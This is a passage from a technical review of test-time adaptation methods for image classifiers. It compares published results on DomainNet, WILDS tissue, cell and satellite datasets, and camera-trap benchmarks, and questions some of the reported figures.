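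The published scores for the ResNet-50 are 88.2 without adaptation, 80.2 with normalization adaptation, 77.3 with entropy minimization and 76.1 with robust pseudo-labeling. The three adapted scores don't match the errors that Rusak and colleagues report for the individual domains. Recalculating from those errors gives 85.9, 82.4 and 81.1. The ranking of the methods stays the same, but the largest gain shrinks from 12.1 points to 7.1. The published scores for EfficientNet-L2, a much stronger model in the same experiment, do match its errors.

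The table gives the 2021 errors in percent. EM stands for entropy minimization and RPL for robust pseudo-labeling.

| Domain | ResNet-50, unadapted | Normalization adaptation | EM | RPL | EfficientNet-L2, unadapted | EM | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 76.0 | 70.2 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Infograph | 89.6 | 88.2 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Painting | 65.1 | 63.5 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
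| Quickdraw | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Real photographs | 40.1 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 37.3 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Sketch | 82.0 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 56.4 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| mDE, published | 88.2 | 80.2 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| mDE, recalculated | 88.2 | 85.9 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 67.2 |

The ResNet-50 gained most on clipart, where entropy minimization lowered its error from 76.0% to 65.1%. The new normalization statistics alone account for about half of that gain. On photographs, they raised the error slightly, from 40.1% to 41.1%, probably because the stored statistics already came from photographs. The learning step then lowered it to 38.4%.

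Error on quick drawings stayed near chance with every method. A random choice among the 1,000 ImageNet classes would misclassify about 99.7% of the drawings, and no method brought the ResNet-50's error below 97.8%. The model made almost no correct predictions before adaptation, so adaptation had little useful to reinforce.

Rusak and colleagues also found that the unadapted ResNet-50 tends to label clipart and paintings "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". In many of its errors, it therefore names the kind of picture instead of the object in it. Entropy minimization still improved the ResNet-50 on all four domains, though it might have been expected to reinforce these answers.

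Adaptation still helped a better-trained model on DomainNet, whereas on PACS better training removed most of the gain from adaptation. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and a similar method, DeepAugment, started with a lower error on sketches than the standard model (75.2% against 82.0%). Robust pseudo-labeling then lowered its error by 13.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the standard model.

EfficientNet-L2 shows that a stronger model can also lose more from adaptation. It has 480 million parameters and was trained on 300 million images outside ImageNet, and before adaptation it beats the standard ResNet-50 in every domain. Entropy minimization improves its average only from 67.2 to 66.8 (lower is better). The error fell by 5.2 points on clipart and 8.4 on sketches, but it rose from 77.9% to 91.3% on infographics, which cancels most of the gain. Even this small improvement depends on the settings.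 When Rusak and colleagues chose the settings for each domain by performance on the other five, the average was 69.2, worse than with no adaptation.

They suspected that the pseudo-labels for infographics and quick drawings were too poor to learn from, since both domains start with very high errors. This is consistent with the quick-drawing results but can't fully explain the infographics results, because the ResNet-50 started with a higher error there than EfficientNet-L2 and still improved by about four points. Hardware limits also forced a batch size of 8 for EfficientNet-L2, compared with 128 for the ResNet-50. The smaller batches make the statistics noisier and lead to 16 times as many updates per pass, although the learning rate was lower. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

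### Models trained on one DomainNet style

Tests with an ImageNet model only cover the case where the training images are mostly photographs. In *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023), Yu, Sheng and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the four styles in DomainNet-126 and tested it on the other three. They tuned each method on one of the twelve pairs, clipart to painting, and used the same settings for the other eleven.

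The next table gives the source model's accuracy in percent and the change from adaptation in percentage points. The published table appears to swap the column headings for models trained on photographs and on sketches, since sketches would otherwise be an easier target than photographs. The version below switches the headings back. Tent ran for ten passes over the target images. AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels, which it refines by comparing similar images, with a loss that makes the features of altered copies of the same image more similar. It trains on the whole target set before predicting.

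| Trained on → tested on | Source model | Normalization adaptation | T3A | Tent, ten passes | AdaContrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart → painting | 49.1 | +2.7 | +6.3 | +2.1 | +10.8 |
| Clipart → photographs | 62.0 | +2.7 | +7.2 | −4.8 | +10.9 |
| Clipart → sketch | 50.5 | +1.0 | +5.6 | +1.7 | +10.1 |
| Painting → clipart | 56.7 | −1.3 | +3.8 | +1.8 | +13.9 |
| Painting → photographs | 74.9 | −1.2 | +2.8 | −5.0 | +3.8 |
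| Painting → sketch | 48.2 | +6.3 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +18.1 |
| Photographs → clipart | 57.2 | −2.5 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +15.6 |
| Photographs → painting | 62.7 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +3.0 | +8.0 |
| Photographs → sketch | 47.8 | −0.2 | +1.9 | +5.3 | +14.5 |
| Sketch → clipart | 58.3 | +3.7 | +5.8 | +4.6 | +15.0 |
| Sketch → painting | 53.0 | +8.7 | +5.8 | +3.9 | +13.7 |
| Sketch → photographs | 60.0 | +7.5 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +15.2 |
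| Average | 56.7 | +2.3 | +4.6 | +1.7 | +12.5 |

Normalization adaptation gained only 2.3 points on DomainNet-126, compared with 13.5 on ImageNet-C in the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues suggest that natural shifts change the means and variances of the features less than corruptions do. That may be true on average, but the gains vary widely between pairs of domains. The model trained on sketches gained on all three targets, by up to 8.7 points, while the model trained on photographs gained essentially nothing and lost 2.5 points on clipart. Statistics from sketches, which contain little color, probably fit other styles badly, while those from photographs transfer better.

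This partly conflicts with the ImageNet-D result, where normalization adaptation improved a model trained on photographs by 5.8 points on clipart. The two models were trained on different photographs and had different sets of classes, so the style of the training images alone doesn't determine the result.

T3A gained on every pair and had the best average of the online methods. The ranking was reversed on ImageNet-C, where online Tent raised accuracy from 18.2% to 43.8% and T3A left it unchanged. A method's success on corrupted images is therefore a poor guide to its performance on DomainNet.

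Tent lost accuracy on all three pairs with photographs as the target and gained on the other nine. The size of the target domain may be one reason. Ten passes over the 70,358 photographs in batches of 64 take about 11,000 updates, compared with about 2,900 for clipart. Rusak and colleagues found on corrupted images that entropy minimization eventually collapses after too many passes, and the model may have begun to drift in the same way on the photographs.

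AdaContrast gained much more than the other methods. It had also beaten Tent in an earlier comparison on DomainNet, but Rusak and colleagues objected that Tent had been run with its default settings. When Yu and colleagues tuned both methods, AdaContrast still beat Tent by 10.8 points. However, this result is for source-free domain adaptation, not for a classifier that has to make predictions immediately.

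The length of the stream matters for online methods too. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports 54.7% accuracy for the source model on a long DomainNet-126 stream. RoTTA, which updates the normalization statistics with a running average, reached only 50.3%. Three variants that kept the original statistics in the "teacher", the copy of the model that provides the training targets, reached 63.3%, 52.3% and 51.8%, so two of them also fell below the source model.

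### Models trained on several DomainNet styles

*Enhancing Test Time Adaptation with Few-shot Guidance* (Luo, Xin and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on all 345 DomainNet classes with leave-one-domain-out evaluation. It used a ResNet-50 and ran the same comparison on PACS and Office-Home, so the three datasets can be compared directly. The table gives the source model's accuracy in percent and the changes in points.

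| Method | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 84.5 | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Normalization adaptation | +0.5 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| Tent | +2.9 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| T3A | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| ETA | +0.5 | −1.2 | +0.9 |
| LAME | +2.1 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| TSD | +4.9 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| PROGRAM | +1.7 | +0.6 | −1.9 |
| DeYO | +3.7 | +0.7 | −2.7 |

Five of the eight methods made the DomainNet model worse, including the two newest, PROGRAM and DeYO, although all eight helped on PACS. TSD, which trains only on confident test images, did best on all three datasets. Luo and colleagues give no uncertainties for these results, so differences of less than a point may be noise.

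As on PACS, normalization adaptation did better after training on one style (a gain of 2.3 points on DomainNet-126) than after training on several (a loss of 1.9 points on the full DomainNet). The comparison is less controlled than on PACS because the full dataset also has infographics, quick drawings and 219 more classes.

Better training can again do as well as adaptation. PCL, a training method for unseen domains, reached 47.7% without adaptation, the same as TSD reached with standard training.

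Luo and colleagues report only the DomainNet average for the eight adaptation methods, so it isn't clear which domains the losses came from. The source model had the most room to improve on infographics (22.1% accuracy) and quick drawings (13.8%).

More information about the target domain helps with quick drawings. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, F-mix, a source-free method that uses the complete unlabeled target set, reached 23.6% accuracy on them. Their own method reached 24.2% and also raised accuracy on infographics to 30.8%. It first trains the source model on a few labeled images from the target domain, typically 5 to 16 per class. With 345 classes, even 5 per class means labeling 1,725 images for each new domain.

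## What happens on satellite images, cell images and tissue slides?

In 2021, Rusak and colleagues tried three adaptation methods on tissue slides, cell images and satellite images from the WILDS benchmark. On tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 63.1% to as much as 91.6%, partly because the source model was unusually weak. On the cell and satellite images, all three methods slightly lowered test accuracy. However, adaptation does help on cell images when each batch comes from a single experiment.

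### One experiment on three datasets

For each dataset, Rusak and colleagues downloaded one source model that the WILDS project had published. The models for Camelyon17 and FMoW are DenseNet-121s, and the one for RxRx1 is a ResNet-50. The researchers then applied normalization adaptation, entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labeling, as they had on DomainNet. The last two methods, which involve learning, made up to ten passes over the images at one of five learning rates.

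The settings were chosen using labeled images from the WILDS validation domains, which are separate from the training and test data, so these results don't depend on oracle selection. But ten passes give the methods more opportunity to learn than an online stream would.

The table gives the 2021 accuracies in percent. The first row for each dataset covers held-out images from the training domains.

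| Images | Source model | Normalization adaptation | Entropy minimization | Robust pseudo-labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, training hospitals | 81.4 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Camelyon17, validation hospital | 88.7 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Camelyon17, test hospital | 63.1 | 88.0 | 91.6 | 91.0 |
| RxRx1, training experiments | 35.9 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| RxRx1, validation experiments | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
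| RxRx1, test experiments | 29.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| FMoW, training years | 60.5 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| FMoW, validation years | 59.2 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| FMoW, test years | 52.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.1 |

The losses are small. A loss of 1.1 points on FMoW is about 240 of the 22,108 test images, and a loss of 0.3 points on RxRx1 is about 100 of 34,432. The RxRx1 test result could equally be described as no effect. The FMoW losses are more likely to be real because they appear with every method and in all three groups of images.

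On FMoW, a developer could have seen from the validation images that it was better to leave the model alone, because every method already did worse on them than the source model. On Camelyon17, results at the validation hospital correctly indicated that adaptation would help, but the gain there was only two to four points, compared with 25 or more at the test hospital.

Rusak and colleagues hypothesized that results differ between the datasets because these methods need a systematic shift, one that affects all the test images in much the same way. Camelyon17 comes close to this because a hospital's stain and scanner alter the colors of all its slides. However, the RxRx1 test set mixes 14 experiments on four types of human cell, and the FMoW test set mixes five regions and the years from 2016 on.

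They also suggested that each test domain has too few images. This explanation seems weak because a few dozen images were enough for normalization adaptation on corrupted photographs. RxRx1 has about 2,500 test images per experiment, and FMoW averages about 2,200 per combination of year and region. They didn't test the main hypothesis directly, which would have required sorting the test images by domain and adapting to each domain separately.

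### How large is the gain on tissue slides?

Entropy minimization gains 28.5 points at the Camelyon17 test hospital. The new normalization statistics alone account for 24.9 of those points, and the learning step adds the other 3.6.

Part of this gain comes from the choice of source model. Accuracy at the test hospital varies so much between training runs that Koh and colleagues ask researchers to submit results from ten random seeds for this dataset. Rusak and colleagues used one model, and its accuracy before adaptation, 63.1%, is seven points below the ten-run average of 70.3%. If an average model also reached 88.0% after normalization adaptation, it would gain 18 points instead of 25. The 25-point gain is about four times the standard deviation between runs, so chance differences can't explain all of it.

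Even at the training hospitals, the source model classified only 81.4% of held-out patches correctly, compared with an average of 93.2% over the ten runs. Normalization adaptation raised this to 97.8%, although there was no new stain to correct. The learned weights were evidently fine, and the stored statistics fit even the training hospitals badly. One possible reason is that WILDS keeps the version of each model that does best at the validation hospital, and its stored statistics may happen to suit that hospital. Some of the improvement at the test hospital, then, probably comes from replacing statistics that would have fit any new hospital badly.

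This result also complicates the hypothesis about mixed domains. The held-out patches come from three hospitals. Unless they arrived one hospital at a time, mixing them did not prevent a 16-point gain.

However, models do lose accuracy at new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained a DenseNet-121 on the same three hospitals and selected the final version using only their data. This model showed no sign of faulty statistics, but its accuracy fell from 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals to 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals, so there is still a lot of accuracy for adaptation to recover.

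**Data augmentation** recovers some of the lost accuracy without adaptation. In the 2021 update of WILDS, Sagawa and colleagues randomly altered the training images, including their colors, which imitates differences in staining. Average accuracy at the test hospital rose from 70.8% to 82.0%. Accuracy still varied as much between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentation designed for stains closed the gap between familiar and new hospitals on a similar dataset.

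Labels from the new hospital have a similar effect. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Normalization adaptation did better without labels in the 2021 experiment, though the one-slide result is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained models on labeled patches together with unlabeled patches from the test hospital, which requires access to the training data. The best method, SwAV, first trains the network to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster and then trains it on the labels. It reached 91.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 2.0 points. Rusak and colleagues reached nearly the same accuracy with far less work by adapting a model that was already trained.

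Ordinary pseudo-labeling reached only 67.7% in the same comparison, while standard training with the same augmentation reached 82.0%. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that continually updating the pseudo-labels from the start of training hurts. Rusak and colleagues instead began with a trained model, and new normalization statistics had already removed most of its errors before pseudo-labeling added three points.

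None of these experiments adapted a model trained with color augmentation. Better training reduced the gains from adaptation on PACS and on corrupted photographs. The same probably applies here, so adaptation would likely add less than 25 points to a well-trained tissue classifier.

### A larger test on tissue slides

Recent evidence is less favorable. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, compared 17 conditions, including no adaptation, on five network architectures. They trained the source models on PatchCamelyon, a related collection of lymph-node patches, and adapted them separately to each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals, using 15,000 patches per hospital. They also tested adaptation on a nine-class colorectal tissue dataset.

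They measured AUC, which for a two-class task is the probability that the model gives a random tumor patch a higher tumor score than a random normal patch. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over both datasets and all architectures, normalization adaptation lowered AUC by 0.016, Tent raised it by 0.001 and T3A lowered it by 0.134.

The average understates the loss from normalization adaptation. Three of the five architectures are transformers, which normally have no batch-normalization layers, and the method left their explanation maps unchanged. If the method changed nothing else in the transformers, the loss on the two convolutional networks was about 0.03.

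These results don't directly contradict the 2021 gain, because AUC and accuracy measure different things. If a new stain raises every patch's tumor score by a similar amount, the model labels too many patches as tumors and loses accuracy, but the scores keep their order, so the AUC stays the same. Adaptation that corrects this error would raise accuracy without changing AUC. Bahumanya and colleagues also used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning them. Still, adapting to one hospital at a time is close to the ideal case for normalization adaptation, and the method did not improve the models' average ability to tell the classes apart.

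T3A was among the safest methods on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, but here it lowered AUC far more than any other method and made the models' confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy. A change of stain may make the confident predictions for a whole class wrong, which would spoil T3A's new templates.

### Cell images, one experiment at a time

Adaptation can handle cell images, despite the RxRx1 result. Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues (2023) showed this in *RxRx1*, using the original, more detailed version of the dataset and a variant of normalization adaptation called adaptive batch normalization. Every batch came from a single experiment, both in training and at test time, so the network always normalized its features relative to other images from the same experiment.

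Accuracy on new experiments rose from 75.1% to 87.1%. Models trained on images from every experiment reached 91.1%, so the method closed three quarters of the gap. The architecture made little difference to the gain. A ResNet-50, the type of network that Rusak and colleagues adapted, improved from 71.7% to 83.9%.

This supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that mixing experiments removed the gain in the 2021 test. Sypetkowski and colleagues changed the training as well as the test batches, so their method isn't strictly test-time adaptation, and a network trained this way may rely on such normalization. The WILDS version of the task is also much harder, since it keeps only three of the six color channels and a quarter of the image area. Adapting the WILDS source model to one experiment at a time would separate these explanations.

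The design of the experiments suits normalization because nearly every treatment appears in every experiment. Class frequencies therefore hardly change, and differences in the average features of two experiments on the same type of cell mostly reflect laboratory conditions. A laboratory also knows which experiment each image belongs to, so sorting the images takes no extra work. Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, still describe adaptive batch normalization as a state-of-the-art approach to this problem. They recommend even narrower batches, each made up of images from a single plate, the tray of small wells in which the cells grow.

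Removing the traces of an experiment from a network's features is not enough by itself to improve accuracy on new experiments. Sypetkowski and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify which experiment an image came from, using those features. It was right for 59.2% of images with the ordinary network and 16.4% with adaptive batch normalization; guessing would give 2%. Gradient reversal, which trains the network to hide the experiment, reduced this to 1.8%, but accuracy on new experiments was 71.2%, lower than the ordinary network's.

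Koh and colleagues give a biological reason why such corrections can do harm. A more concentrated growth medium and increased activity of certain genes both make cells multiply, so a method that removes every sign of faster growth would also remove evidence about the treatment.

Much higher accuracy is possible with extra information about the test experiments. The best entrants in a 2019 competition on the original RxRx1 images classified the treatments almost perfectly. They had the true labels of the control wells on each test plate and used them to start pseudo-labeling. Some methods also used the fact that each treatment normally occurs once per experiment.

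### Satellite images and the worst region

A change in the camera explains little of the drop in accuracy on FMoW. Koh and colleagues found no sharp drop after a new satellite sensor, WorldView-3, came into use in 2014. Accuracy instead declines gradually over time, which suggests that changes on the ground are responsible. Updating the normalization statistics can correct an overall change in color or contrast, but it doesn't give the model information about what newer buildings look like.

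The decline also varies widely by region. On images from the training years, the source models of Koh and colleagues classified 69.1% of African images correctly, a higher share than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 and later, their accuracy was only 32.3% in Africa and at least 55% in every other region. The African images also show fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes, so a change in class frequencies probably contributes.

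Rusak and colleagues reported average accuracy for FMoW, although the benchmark's main metric is accuracy in the worst region. Koh and colleagues' regional accuracies imply that African images make up only about a tenth of the test set, so a five-point change there would move the average by half a point. Normalization adaptation lowered the average by 1.1 points, but accuracy in Africa could have fallen sharply, stayed the same or even risen. The average also includes every image, but the worst-region score leaves out those in a small category called "Other" (*Chaos Is a LADDER*, 2026).

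The 2021 WILDS update gives worst-region results for methods that use unlabeled images from the test years during training. These methods have more information than test-time adaptation because they keep access to the labeled training data. The table shows worst-region accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs. All models were trained with data augmentation.

| Training method | Worst-region accuracy | Standard deviation |
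|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no unlabeled images | 34.8 | 1.5 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 33.7 | 0.2 |
| SwAV | 36.3 | 1.0 |
| Noisy Student | 37.8 | 0.6 |
| Standard training, with true labels for the extra images | 58.7 | 1.4 |

Noisy Student is a slower form of pseudo-labeling. It fully trains a model, uses it to label the extra images, trains a new model on altered versions of those images, and repeats. It gained three points in the worst region, while the gain was 24 points when Sagawa and colleagues supplied the true labels for the extra images. More images from the right years and regions can clearly help, but the model's own predictions are much less useful than true labels.

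Methods that train a model in advance to adapt have scored higher, with *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reaching 46.5% worst-region accuracy, but they require changes to the training stage. Such training does not always help on FMoW. ARM-BN, which prepares a network for normalization adaptation, trailed *Meta-DMoE* (2022) in average accuracy by 4.8 points on Camelyon17 and 25.0 points on FMoW.

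## Does adaptation help on camera-trap images?

In two direct tests, the standard test-time adaptation methods did not improve species recognition on iWildCam. On TerraIncognita, a smaller collection of camera-trap photographs, T3A and one variant of Tent lowered the accuracy of a strong source model. In a 2026 study, even training a wildlife model on correctly labeled images from a camera often made it less accurate on later images from the same camera.

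### Why iWildCam looked suitable

Koh and colleagues named iWildCam as a candidate for test-time adaptation when they released WILDS in 2020. All images from one camera share a location, background and viewing angle, so even unlabeled images from a new camera reveal a lot about the conditions there. The owner also knows which camera took each image and can adapt to one camera at a time. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) lists 42,791 test images from 48 cameras. That average of almost 900 per camera is far more than the few dozen images that normalization adaptation needed on corrupted photographs.

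A batch can be unrepresentative even when the background is steady. Camera traps often take bursts of pictures as an animal passes, so 64 consecutive images may show only two or three animals. Statistics computed from such a batch reflect those animals as well as the location.

### Direct tests on iWildCam

There is little direct evidence. Rusak and colleagues wrote in 2021 that initial experiments on iWildCam showed no improvement, but they gave no scores or settings. It isn't clear whether the methods had no effect or made results worse.

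*Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) reports scores with standard deviations. It tests Tent with two optimizers, SGD and Adam, which use different rules to update the parameters from a gradient. The iWildCam column is almost certainly macro F1, because the source model's score of 31.0 matches the macro F1 that Koh and colleagues reported for their own model. The Camelyon17 column gives accuracy in percent.

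| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
| Normalization adaptation | 30.5 ± 0.4 | 89.9 ± 1.5 |
| Tent with SGD | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 91.4 ± 0.9 |
| Tent with Adam | 18.3 ± 0.4 | 64.1 ± 12.2 |

On iWildCam, normalization adaptation and Tent with SGD scored within 1.1 points of the source model, whose score varies by about that much. This result is closer to no effect than to a clear loss. A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain it, because the same two methods gained about 20 points on tissue slides.

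Tent with Adam lost 12.7 points on iWildCam. It also lost accuracy on Camelyon17, where Tent with SGD did best, so the optimizer and its step size probably caused much of the loss, rather than anything particular to camera traps.

Some evidence also suggests that the recomputed statistics are part of the problem. *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (2023), which is mainly about training models to adapt, includes experiments that adapt models to new iWildCam cameras using a few images from each. Updating the whole normalization layer lowered performance because a few images gave unstable means and variances. Keeping the stored statistics fixed and updating only the scales and shifts improved performance. Sorting the images by camera is therefore not enough if each camera supplies only a few.

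### TerraIncognita, one location at a time

Beery and colleagues released TerraIncognita in 2018. The version commonly used for adaptation has 24,778 images of wild animals in ten classes, taken at four locations. Jin and colleagues trained their AIDGN model on three locations and tested it on the fourth, with the same three adaptation methods as on PACS and Office-Home. The table shows their 2022 accuracies in percent, with the change from the unadapted model in brackets.

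| Test location | AIDGN, unadapted | T3A | Tent-BN | Tent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 54.7 | 49.4 (−5.3) | 46.6 (−8.1) | 55.8 (+1.1) |
| L38 | 46.8 | 48.8 (+2.0) | 43.7 (−3.1) | 46.3 (−0.5) |
| L43 | 57.6 | 53.7 (−3.9) | 48.4 (−9.2) | 57.6 (0.0) |
| L46 | 38.5 | 35.9 (−2.6) | 35.0 (−3.5) | 38.3 (−0.2) |
| Average | 49.4 | 46.9 (−2.5) | 43.4 (−6.0) | 49.5 (+0.1) |

Tent-BN lowered accuracy at all four locations, and T3A lowered it at three. Tent-C made almost no difference, although it had lowered accuracy the most of the three methods on PACS. The reported uncertainties are mostly between one and two points, so T3A's gain at L38 may be due to chance, but its loss at L100 is too large for chance to explain.

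Each test set came from a single location, so a mixture of cameras can't explain these losses. Rusak and colleagues had suggested that mixed domains explained their own result on iWildCam. Mixing may still contribute to that result, but adaptation can evidently hurt performance on camera-trap images without it.

The type of shift may matter more. Tent-BN lowered the same source model's accuracy by less than a point on PACS and on Office-Home, but by 7.2 points on VLCS, whose four domains are all collections of photographs. When the domains don't differ much in style, normalizing the final features corrects little and can remove information that the classifier needs.

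Jin and colleagues tested the two substitutes for Tent, but neither Tent itself nor ordinary normalization adaptation. Their source model, AIDGN, is also stronger than a model from standard training (49.4% against about 46%). On PACS, T3A helped a standard model but not AIDGN, so it might do less harm on TerraIncognita after standard training.

### Unlabeled images from thousands of other cameras

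For the 2021 update of WILDS, Sagawa and colleagues added 819,120 unlabeled images from 3,215 cameras that appear in none of the labeled splits, and tested methods that use these images during training. This isn't test-time adaptation, and none of the unlabeled images came from the test cameras, but the results show how much a model can learn about camera traps in general from unlabeled images.

Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on FMoW, with unlabeled satellite images from the test years. To check that their implementations worked, they also trained on DomainNet's photographs, with unlabeled sketches available, and tested on its sketches. The table gives the scores on the new domains, with standard deviations in brackets. Data augmentation was used for every row except the first.

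| Training method | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst-region accuracy | DomainNet sketches, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 30.6 (1.1) | 33.7 (1.5) | 34.9 (0.2) |
| Standard training | 32.2 (1.2) | 34.8 (1.5) | 35.9 (0.3) |
| CORAL | 27.9 (0.4) | 34.1 (0.6) | 33.6 (0.6) |
| DANN | 31.9 (1.4) | 34.6 (1.7) | 39.4 (0.8) |
| Pseudo-labeling | 30.3 (0.4) | 33.7 (0.2) | 36.1 (0.4) |
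| FixMatch | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.1 (2.0) | 50.2 (0.4) |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 (0.7) | 37.8 (0.6) | 39.7 (0.2) |
| SwAV | 29.0 (2.0) | 36.3 (1.0) | 38.2 (0.4) |
| Standard training, with true labels for the extra images | 44.0 (2.3) | 58.7 (1.4) | not run |

None of the six methods that use unlabeled images beat standard training on iWildCam, although all except CORAL did on DomainNet. The difference was largest for FixMatch, which takes the model's label for a lightly altered image and trains the model to give the same label to a heavily altered copy. It gained 14.3 points on DomainNet's sketches and lost 1.2 on iWildCam.

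CORAL did worst on iWildCam, scoring 4.3 points below standard training. In this experiment, it pulls the labeled and unlabeled features toward the same mean and covariance. Normalization adaptation does something similar at test time, and CORAL carries a similar risk if the two groups of cameras photograph different animals. DANN, which trains the features so that a second network can't tell labeled from unlabeled images, made no clear difference.

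The unlabeled images contain useful information. When Sagawa and colleagues supplied the images' true labels, macro F1 rose from 32.2 to 44.0 on new cameras and from 47.0 to 54.6 on familiar ones. The methods couldn't extract that information without labels, and the same was largely true on FMoW.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that differences between cameras cause the problem. The original tests of FixMatch drew labeled and unlabeled images from the same source, so the model's labels for the unlabeled images were probably more accurate. On iWildCam, the model has to label images from cameras that are not in its labeled training data, which is the task it already does poorly.

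The comparison with DomainNet is not entirely fair. On DomainNet, the methods had unlabeled images in the target style, and Sagawa and colleagues tuned the methods using the true labels of those images. On iWildCam, they tuned on labeled images from separate validation cameras. Part of the advantage on sketches therefore comes from better information about the target. This information is unlikely to explain all of FixMatch's 14-point gain, since they tuned standard training on DomainNet the same way.

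### Adapting to one camera over time

The largest study of adaptation to individual cameras uses labels. In March 2026, Jeon, Tian and colleagues argued in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* that ecologists mostly need a model that stays accurate at one fixed site as seasons and animals change. They built the StreamTrap benchmark from 546 cameras in 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 images spanning at least six months.

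The procedure follows the life of a camera:

1. The images are split into 30-day intervals, and intervals with fewer than 200 images join a neighboring one.
2. After each interval, the model trains on all labeled images that the camera has collected so far.
3. The updated model then classifies test images from the next interval.

An animal detector crops each picture to the animal and some of its surroundings, so the task contains no empty images and less background than iWildCam. The score is per-species accuracy, averaged over species and then over intervals. The main results exclude species with fewer than ten images in an interval.

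The starting model is BioCLIP 2, which was trained on many biological images and text and can recognize over 800,000 species. It needs a list of the species that might appear at a camera, but no training on that camera's images. Without adaptation, its accuracy averages 84.3% across the 546 cameras. It exceeds 90% on 161 cameras but lies between 50% and 80% on another 162, so many sites have room for improvement.

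Jeon and colleagues compared several kinds of labeled training on 20 cameras, chosen to cover the whole range from easy to hard.

| Model | Average accuracy, % | Cameras where it did worse than the unadapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted BioCLIP 2 | 75.8 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past labels | 53.2 | 20 of 20 |
| Improved recipe on past labels | 82.2 | 5 of 20 |
| Improved recipe on labels from all intervals | 90.4 | 0 of 20 |

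Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, lowered accuracy on every camera, even though the labels were correct and the model could use every one collected from that camera up to that point. The drop ranged from 0.4 to 54.6 points, and the largest was from 66.0% to 11.4%.

### Why correct labels can do harm

Jeon and colleagues give two reasons. First, only a few species appear often at any one camera. The two most common classes account for about 71% of the images at an average camera. They have about 4,500 images between them, and the two rarest have about 49. Ordinary training on such data favors the common animals, but the score weights every species equally.

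Second, the mix of animals changes from one interval to the next. Jeon and colleagues measure this with

$$D_t = \sum_{k}\lvert q_{k,t+1}-q_{k,t}\rvert, \qquad \text{TCDS} = \frac{D_1+D_2+\dots+D_{T-1}}{T-1}$$

where $q_{k,t}$ is the share of images in interval $t$ that show species $k$, and $T$ is the number of intervals. The value is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if no species ever appears in two consecutive intervals. One of their example cameras scores 0.12 and another 0.77. At 0.77, an average of 39% of the images would have to change species to turn one interval's mix into the next.

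Change over time is only part of the problem. Even when the researchers trained on labeled images from all intervals, including the intervals they tested on, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the unadapted model on 214 of the 546 cameras.

The improved recipe has two parts. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, so the model forgets less. Balanced softmax changes the training loss for an image of species $y$ to

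$$\ell = -\log\frac{n_y\,e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{s_c}}$$

where $s_c$ is the model's score for species $c$ and $n_c$ is the number of training images of that species. The counts give common species a head start during training. To get a rare animal right, the model has to learn a score high enough to overcome it. Predictions then use the scores without the counts, which removes the head start.

LoRA and balanced softmax gave a clear gain only when combined. In a test on 20 cameras with labels from all intervals, ordinary fine-tuning reached 85.9%, LoRA alone 86.0%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, and the two together 90.3%.

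### When adaptation to a site failed

In the realistic setting, with past labels only, the improved recipe helped most where the unadapted model was weak. It raised accuracy by 5.6 to 26.8 points on the eight cameras where BioCLIP 2 started below 73%. On the other twelve cameras, it lowered accuracy on five and never raised it by more than 7.1 points. Jeon and colleagues describe the recipe as consistently better than the unadapted model, but their results for these cameras don't support that.

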